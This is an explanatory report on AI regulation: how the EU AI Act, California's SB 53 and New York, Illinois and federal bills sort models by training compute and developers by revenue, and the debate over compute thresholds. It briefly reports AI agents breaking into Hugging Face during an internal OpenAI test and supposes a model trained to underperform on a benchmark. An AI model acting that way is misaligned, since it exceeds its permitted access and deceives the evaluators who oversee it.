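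The exception works somewhat like a rebuttable presumption, but the provider assesses its own rebuttal and does not need an authority's approval before selling the system. The provider must document its assessment before the sale, give the document to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing this registration. Two months later, the EU's data protection board and data protection supervisor objected in a joint opinion, warning that the change would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim the exception too freely. The legislators kept registration but required less information. Providers must still describe the system's purpose and name the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise why the system is not high-risk or list the countries where they offer it.

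The shorter entry saves very little work, since the provider has to write the full assessment anyway. It also makes the database less useful to anyone who wants to check how the exception is used. A journalist or a rejected job applicant can see that a company considers its hiring tool a "narrow procedural task", but not why. An authority can ask for the reasons, but the database gives it less information for deciding which companies to ask.

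### Machinery and duplicated duties

The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The network that stops a robot arm when a hand comes near can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it writes under powers the legislators have given it. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, along with those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

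This gives a robot manufacturer one law to follow instead of two and, in principle, keeps much the same protection. However, the provisions to be carried over do not include Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers. A factory that buys the robot arm will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign trained people to oversee it or to keep its logs, although workplace safety law still applies. Nobody can judge the rest of the change until the Commission has written the new requirements.

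For products that remain in Section A, the Commission can limit most of the main duties for high-risk AI where the product law already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this covers. The law on medical devices, for example, already requires manufacturers to manage risks, so parts of the AI Act's risk-management duty may be redundant for them. But a general duty to manage a device's risks would be a poor substitute for specific rules on biased training data.

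The legislators seem inconsistent about how much the AI Act overlaps with the product laws. In recital 5, they justify the new power partly by the need to reduce duplication. In recital 37, they write that the Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", because it covers risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. If recital 37 is right, the Commission should find few duties it can safely limit.

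### New dates

The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for the product route. These dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Legal 500 stresses that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model as a whole. If a provider sells one unit of a lift's door detector in July 2028, before the duties begin, it can go on selling identical units afterwards without meeting them. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems were previously exempt.

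The exemption suits hardware that stays the same for ten years. It helps the developer of a hiring tool less, because they will probably want to replace the underlying model within months. It also rewards companies for launching shortly before the deadline, and it could discourage a manufacturer from making a safety improvement large enough to count as a significant change.

### Standards and guidelines

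Late standards were a main reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards for high-risk systems, due by April 2025, and later extended the deadline to August 2025. The organisations missed both deadlines. By October 2026 they had published only the quality management standard, EN 18286, and the rest were still in development.

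The missing standards also affect who has to assess a product. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps this option for products with high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 supports Article 17, so it covers none of them. If the other standards or specifications aren't ready by August 2028, these manufacturers will need an outside assessor, even though high-risk AI does not by itself require one under the Omnibus.

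The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing the classification guidelines, releasing a draft on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. In mid-November, the Legal 500's article on hiring still described the guidelines as a draft. The draft came out seven weeks before the EU adopted the Omnibus, so the final version will have to fit the amended definition of a safety component. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

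### Too narrow or still too broad?

Those who think the narrowing went too far can point out that classification now depends heavily on how the provider describes its product. Under the purpose test, a program described as reducing collisions is a safety component, but the same code described as making driving more comfortable may not be. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer the second description. The failure test limits this problem because it covers components whose malfunction would be dangerous, however the provider describes them. It is less effective for programs whose failures cause harm only in combination with something else, such as a maintenance predictor that misses a fault when the emergency brake also fails.

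The opposite complaint is that the failure test still covers too much. SRD Rechtsanwälte point out that it includes systems that seem at first to have nothing to do with safety, and they expect the draft guidelines to widen the high-risk rules in practice. Because the Omnibus left this test in the definition, calling a product an optimisation tool might not keep it out of the high-risk tier.

It seems right to be broad here, because a person injured by a lift is no better off if the faulty program was meant to save electricity. But the companies' complaint about uncertainty is fair, because they can't apply the failure test consistently until they know which other safeguards they may count. The Commission could remove much of that uncertainty with a few worked examples in the final guidelines.

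Manufacturers in other sectors may also ask why only machinery moved to Section B. In December 2025 the Commission proposed the same move for medical devices, in a separate revision of their rules. The Omnibus left them in Section A, so a company that makes both industrial and surgical robots has to follow two different arrangements for what may be very similar AI. The legislators justify the machinery move by "the specific nature of machinery" and the need for simpler rules, but a maker of surgical robots could say much the same about its own sector.

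## How do laws sort AI models by training compute and developer revenue?

A system is usually in the high-risk tier because of what its provider intends it to do. This test works for a lift controller or a hiring tool, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what most of its customers will build. The EU and three American states therefore sort these models by training compute, which a developer can estimate before the model has any customers. The state laws then sort the developers by revenue.

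### The EU's two tiers for models

The AI Act requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality" but does not specify how many tasks it must be able to perform, or how competently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies criteria that are easier to check. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

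A chess program fails the second condition even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A speech transcription program meets both conditions, but the Commission would still not treat it as general-purpose because it does only one task. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still qualify if it does many different tasks well.

The figure is based on a recital in the Act, in which legislators wrote that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size and got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One model had only 600 million parameters but meets the criterion, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another had 3.8 billion parameters but misses the criterion, because its training took only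 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission prefers compute to a parameter count because compute reflects both model size and the amount of training data.

Providers in this lower tier mostly have to produce documents. According to the European Commission, they must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these models), provide information to companies that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

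The upper tier is for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk at 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. A provider in this tier must evaluate its model, including by having testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft.

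These duties apply throughout a model's life, which the Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run, well before release. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers in either tier up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

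Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large training run starts. A notification may therefore arrive months before the model is finished. It must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the company calculated it.

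The provider can use the notification to argue that its model does not belong in the upper tier. It usually does this by showing that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture and training data. To succeed, the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The upper-tier duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

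The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for moving a model out of the upper tier. Training a model to refuse questions about weapons helps the developer meet its duty to reduce risk but does not remove that duty. This seems right, since otherwise a company could escape the rules on safeguards by adding safeguards, and nobody would check whether they worked.

The definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the level a model must reach to meet it rises over time. As competitors train larger models, the provider of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case each year that its model falls short of that level. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the compute threshold, so the same argument would be harder to make at 2 × 10^26. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

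The Commission decides whether a model below 10^25 FLOP belongs in the upper tier using the criteria in Annex XIII, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results, and the number of users. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

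Article 51 puts a model in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, and compute above a threshold only creates a presumption that it does. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below that threshold, would still be in the upper tier if it matched the best models. But in the Commission's reading, only the compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify, so the provider would have the other duties of the upper tier without having to tell the Commission that its model was in it.

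### What the EU counts as training compute

Developers train modern models in several stages and may use other models to produce the training data, so a model's total training compute depends on which work they include. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the lower tier, it counts only compute that directly updates the parameters.

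| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other work that updates the parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model |
| Generating private synthetic data (training data that a model produces), including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or starts from | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate |
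| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the developer's staff something |

If a developer has a model write 100 solutions to a problem and trains on the best 10, the developer must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

A developer can estimate the total from the size of the model and its data, as described earlier, or from its hardware. The hardware formula is

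*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and *U* the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. With 10,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and reach 40% of it, a developer gets to 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. To reach 10^26 in the same time, it would need 100,000 chips.

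The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate, so a company that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and be over the threshold. Providers that expect to stay below the threshold must therefore still track their actual compute use.

### How 10^26 became the American threshold

The American threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's, comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026) describes the order as the most notable of his administration's actions on AI. The order told the Commerce Department to make companies report on models trained with more compute than this, including safety test results and how they protected the parameters from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold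 was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

By then California's legislators had used the figure in Senate Bill 1047, which they passed in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The cost test would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. If the price of compute halved, a model that had cost $150 million to train would cost $75 million, and the bill would not cover an identical model trained at the new price.

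Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it targeted the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes as a milder successor. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish and report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that in other states, too, the most demanding bills failed and those closer to existing industry practice became law.

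SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations despite Newsom's objection to sorting models by size, but drops the cost test. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

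### Why reinforcement learning matters to the total

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the developer's software adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning:

8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26.

SB 53 counts both stages, so this is a frontier model. If the law counted only pre-training, the model's compute would be 20% below the threshold and its developer would have no duties under SB 53. The model is in the EU's upper tier either way.

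The company may also come under the law before it has used that much compute, because a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to train one and intends to use enough compute. If the company planned both stages from the beginning, it became a frontier developer on the first day of pre-training. It became one later if it added the second stage only after seeing disappointing test results, even though the total compute would be the same.

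SB 53 does not specify which parts of reinforcement learning to count. The model generates many attempts for each adjustment to its parameters, and the attempts can take most of the compute. In the example, if the attempts took 2.5 × 10^25 operations and the adjustments 0.5 × 10^25, a company that counted only the adjustments would report a total of 8.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The more natural reading of "computing for" reinforcement learning includes the attempts. The law also doesn't mention synthetic data, which the EU counts if it is private, so the same model could have a higher total under the EU's rules than under SB 53.

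### California's two tiers of developer

A frontier developer's revenue determines how much it has to do. The developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| All frontier developers | Large frontier developers must also |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model | Add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played |
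| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Send the state regular summaries of any risk assessments for models they use internally, every three months by default |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Make no such statements about whether they follow their own framework |
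| | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year |

The framework has to describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using them itself. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

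The basic transparency report contains far less. It gives the company's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A smaller frontier developer therefore doesn't have to publish whether anyone has checked that its model can't help make a nerve agent. It must report a critical safety incident, but the harm may already have happened by then.

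The revenue test has some odd effects. Money from investors is not revenue, so a company that raises $5 billion but has nothing to sell is in the lower tier. A small lab owned by a supermarket chain is in the upper tier because the chain's revenue also counts. A company can also change tiers on January 1 without changing its models.

Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million during drafting. The enacted text gives only a general reason that might apply, which is to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This is a good argument for a revenue test but not for any particular amount. It also doesn't fit some of the affected companies well, because a small company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations may not be behind the frontier. California must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

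### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version passed by the state legislature in 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in March 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the act and California's SB 53 are now largely identical in scope. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful".

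The change from spending to revenue matters for some companies. A start-up that had spent $300 million training frontier models and earned nothing would have been subject to every duty under the first version, but it falls in the lower tier under the amended one.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them. Both allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

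The main addition in Illinois is an annual independent compliance audit, which will start in 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. California requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess their models, but it does not require an audit.

Utah's legislators considered the same two thresholds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), their bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

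### The federal bills

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have used the states' 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and added a third, under which only companies with revenue above $50 million would count as frontier developers. Companies with less revenue would have had no duties, however large their models were.

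The draft would have required more of large developers than any state law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they would have had to hire a licensed outside auditor within a year and again every six months. The auditor would have judged whether the company complied and whether its measures were adequate. The draft also dropped the requirement that a catastrophe happen in a single incident, so a fraud that took $1 billion from thousands of victims over a year might count. In return, it would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years.

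The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills. They introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The act keeps the 10^26 threshold, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the developer's size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

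On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her fellow sponsor, Obernolte, had not agreed to her changes, and she might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She had not published the text of a bill by the end of November. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But a Republican president can veto whatever they pass. No federal law yet uses these tiers.

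### Three developers in five places

Three imaginary companies offer their models in the EU and throughout the United States. The first is a retail group that trained its own shopping assistant, a language model that can also write, translate and program. The second is a start-up that offers the model from the reinforcement learning example. The third is an established AI lab. The table uses the New York rules that apply from January 2027 and the Great American AI Act as its sponsors drafted it in June.

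| | Retail group | Start-up | Established lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Revenue last year | $40 billion | $30 million | $6 billion |
| EU | Lower tier | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| California | Not covered | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| New York | Not covered | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Illinois | Not covered | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer, with yearly audits from 2028 |
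| Federal draft | Not covered | Not covered | Large frontier developer, with audits every six months |

The retail group's revenue doesn't matter in the United States, because a company must first meet the compute test. In the EU, the group must provide the documents required in the lower tier, even though it built the model for its own shop.

The laws differ on the start-up. In the EU, it must test its model for systemic risks and reduce them, and the Act makes no exception for its size. In the three states, it must provide a short transparency report and report serious incidents. Under the federal draft, it would have no duties. If it trained a second model ten times as large, its American duties would stay the same until its revenue grew.

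### Should the law regulate companies instead of models?

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that lawmakers should focus on the large companies at the frontier of AI rather than on individual models or their uses. Such a law would apply to a company once its size or activity, measured for example by annual spending on AI research and development, passed a threshold. It would then govern how the company manages risk across all its work.

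One of their reasons is that a threshold for training compute may not last. Developers can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. A law tied to individual models would need revision whenever the methods changed, but frontier companies will probably keep spending very large sums whichever methods they use.

They also point out that some risks don't come from any one model. A company may let thieves copy its training methods, or use an unfinished model for its own research. Rules that apply only once a model is on sale would miss both risks. Under a spending threshold, small companies and universities would be exempt without having to count training operations.

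In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so it could not cover a new model at launch. A duty on the company as a whole, like California's requirement to manage the risks of internal use, would be more likely to cover a breach like this.

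The main objection to company-based thresholds is that a small company can also build a dangerous model, especially as training gets cheaper. California's legislators acknowledge in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. That law would come too late if the first sign of the problem were a catastrophe. A company-based law can also cover too much, such as a carmaker that spends billions on AI for driving but never trains a model that could help someone make a weapon. Companies could also try to stay below a threshold by moving work to a subsidiary, though SB 53 guards against this by adding up the revenue of affiliates.

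Even when a law applies to companies rather than models, someone has to decide which models to test. Regulators could leave that choice to the company, but the company would then have to define a threshold in its own framework.

The state laws already combine the two approaches. Compute decides whether a company is covered, and a large developer's framework then applies to all its frontier models, including unreleased ones. This seems a reasonable compromise, but the laws use revenue to decide which developers count as large, and revenue is a weak way to identify the companies that need a framework because it reflects last year's sales rather than the models now being built, which are the source of the danger. New York's original test, spending on compute, would have put a start-up with little revenue in the upper tier if its training had cost more than $100 million. The case for revenue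 is mostly practical, since companies already calculate it for their accounts and would find it harder to agree on which chips and experiments belong to a frontier model.

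## How well does training compute stand in for capability and risk?

Legislators chose training compute because they expected models trained with more of it to be more capable, and more capable models to be more dangerous. Both expectations are roughly right, but legislators can't use them to work out how many training operations make a model dangerous.

### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute the most suitable metric for finding models that deserve a closer look. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the patterns researchers have measured in how a model's loss, or how badly it predicts its data, falls as developers use more compute. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and a model that does better can usually do more harm if misused.

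That makes three links: from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk. Heim and Koessler accept that all three are imperfect. Even strong links weaken quickly when they are joined. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and each stage depended only on the one before it, then in a simple linear model the correlation between compute and risk would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51,

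and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is invented, but the multiplication shows how compute can be a useful guide to capability and still a very crude one to risk.

Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it in advance and so protect its computers before there is a model to steal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that governments sometimes learn what a model can do only after its release, when it may already have caused serious harm. A cloud company can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that chips for the main training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so thresholds at these levels spare universities and most start-ups from the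 rules.

They also think a compute threshold is hard to evade. A company could train its model to do badly on a particular benchmark without losing the underlying ability, but using less compute with the same methods would produce a worse model.

They propose using compute only as an initial filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would then determine most of the safeguards. US environmental regulators treat contaminated sites in a similar way, carrying out a thorough risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a screening level. Tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but a dangerous model that it misses may never be tested, which is a reason to set the threshold fairly low.

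Heim and Koessler's 2024 recommendation that regulators count only pre-training compute has aged badly. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. But they wrote before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning after pre-training, the stage that sets them apart from earlier models. The EU and California both count the compute used in this stage, while the 2024 recommendation would leave it out.

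### The same capability for less compute

Researchers keep finding better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods, so a given capability takes fewer operations each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor *g* every year, then after *t* years it is

*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) / *g*^*t*.

If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. A model with that capability would then fall below both the American and EU thresholds. If efficiency only doubles each year, the figure is 1.25 × 10^25, which is still in the EU's upper tier. Whether the EU's upper tier still covers such a model therefore depends on the rate, and Heim and Koessler found only a few papers that had tried to measure it.

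The cost falls even faster because chips also improve. Heim and Koessler cite research in which the compute a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years. Combined with a threefold efficiency gain each year, this would cut the cost of a $70 million training run to just under $1 million in three years. Many developers that the threshold was meant to exempt could then afford to train a model as capable as those it was meant to cover.

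Developers can also copy capability from an existing model. In distillation, they train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the student took 3 × 10^24. The European Commission doesn't count the teacher's training towards the student's total, but it does count the compute used to generate the student's private training data. The student therefore stays below 10^25 unless generating that data took another 7 × 10^24 operations. New York's legislature originally included distilled models in its rules but removed them in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Students rarely gain all of the teacher's abilities, and only a test can show whether a student has a particular dangerous one.

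Fine-tuning can also add capability, typically with less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone could take a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, train it further to find flaws in software, and stay well below 10^26.

Training compute also excludes what a model does in use, where it can reason for longer or make many attempts at the same problem. If it finds a working attack on a program in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

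1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

Making repeated attempts with a model works best where success is easy to recognise, such as when an attack either gains access to a system or doesn't. The model's training compute is the same whether the user makes one attempt or 50.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, including better prompting, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model pre-trained with 10^25 operations could then perform like an unimproved one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold. They argue that these methods are unlikely to let a model overtake one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some of the methods work better on larger models. That seems plausible for models of the same generation. But a fixed threshold works only if the models below it stay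 harmless, and those just below it could become more capable even if they never overtake the larger ones.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold may speed up the search for efficiency. The added incentive is probably small, because a developer who cuts a run from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP already saves $63 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The rule is more likely to affect a developer who plans to use 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, since they could trim 5% and lose very little capability.

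### Hooker's critique and the replies

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024). Hooker, a computer scientist who headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Much of her evidence is about small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.6% to 77.2% in two years. But these comparisons use parameters, while the laws count operations, and a small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. In the Commission's example, a model with 600 million parameters used more compute than one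 with 3.8 billion.

The smaller models that beat larger ones also tend to be newer. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, defends thresholds because frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. This is compatible with Hooker's examples, since a small new model can beat a large old one even while the best current model is still very large.

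Hooker also objected that nobody had justified the choice of 10^25 or 10^26. Heim and Koessler partly explain it. In mid-2024 the leading models had used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so the EU's threshold covered models at the frontier and the American one covered only models beyond it. This doesn't show that anything dangerous starts at either figure. Two years later, the Center for Data Innovation still found no strong technical basis for either threshold.

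Her complaint that governments had not specified how to count training compute has been better addressed, at least in Europe, where the Commission's 2025 guidelines cover synthetic data and merged models, among other things. Products that combine several models are harder to classify. Each model may be well below the threshold even though the combination is very capable. But if regulators added up the compute used to train each model, a company could move into a higher tier by adding a second model from another supplier.

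Her strongest example of a misplaced threshold comes from biology. President Biden's order set a lower limit for biological models, at 10^23 operations. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six but was not clearly riskier than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided this limit by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure about compute limits for biology. Specialised biological tools use roughly a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so many labs could cross a limit low enough to catch them.

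Their main reply to Hooker is that she paid too little attention to what thresholds are for. A threshold used as a filter doesn't have to measure risk, so it hasn't failed if some models above it are harmless. This answers a good part of her essay, but not the point about efficiency. As models need less compute to reach the same capability, a fixed threshold will miss more of the models it was meant to catch.

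### How many models cross the thresholds

As models need less compute to reach a given capability, dangerous ones can fall below a compute threshold, but growing budgets also push more models over it. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is a forecast by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its researchers projected the size of the largest training run from spending, chip performance and training time. They then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest run much as they have been since 2010, with some adjustment for how many are close to it, and counted how many would exceed each threshold.

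| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited. It also counts all versions built on one training run as a single model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. A law that treats each version separately would cover more models. The forecast also leaves out many models far below the frontier. At least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, but Epoch considered only 156 of them notable.

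In an older forecast, Epoch AI expected the top models to pass 10^26 operations in 2024 if growth continued. By Epoch's estimates, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, so the forecast was only slightly early. Epoch's list of models, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 at or above 10^25 operations. Only two have estimates above 10^26: Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, much less certainly, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. For the median forecast to hold, about 28 more would have to pass 10^26 by the start of 2027, and the list ends too early to show whether they have. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

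Epoch could not rule out another 22 models, because developers often keep the relevant figures secret. For many language models, it estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When its researchers tested this method on models whose compute they knew, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU's threshold, but the model actually took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it.

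These errors qualify the claim that outsiders can verify compute. A cloud company can verify it from records of chip use, but a researcher who has only benchmark scores can only estimate it. If the developer owns its data centres, no separate cloud company has those records. Estimates based on benchmark scores also aren't evidence that compute predicts capability, because researchers assume that it does when making them.

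### Thresholds that move

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, if trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest today. Starting from Grok 3, that would be 4.6 × 10^29 operations, or 4,600 times the American threshold of 10^26. The term "frontier" would then no longer suit a model trained with compute near that threshold.

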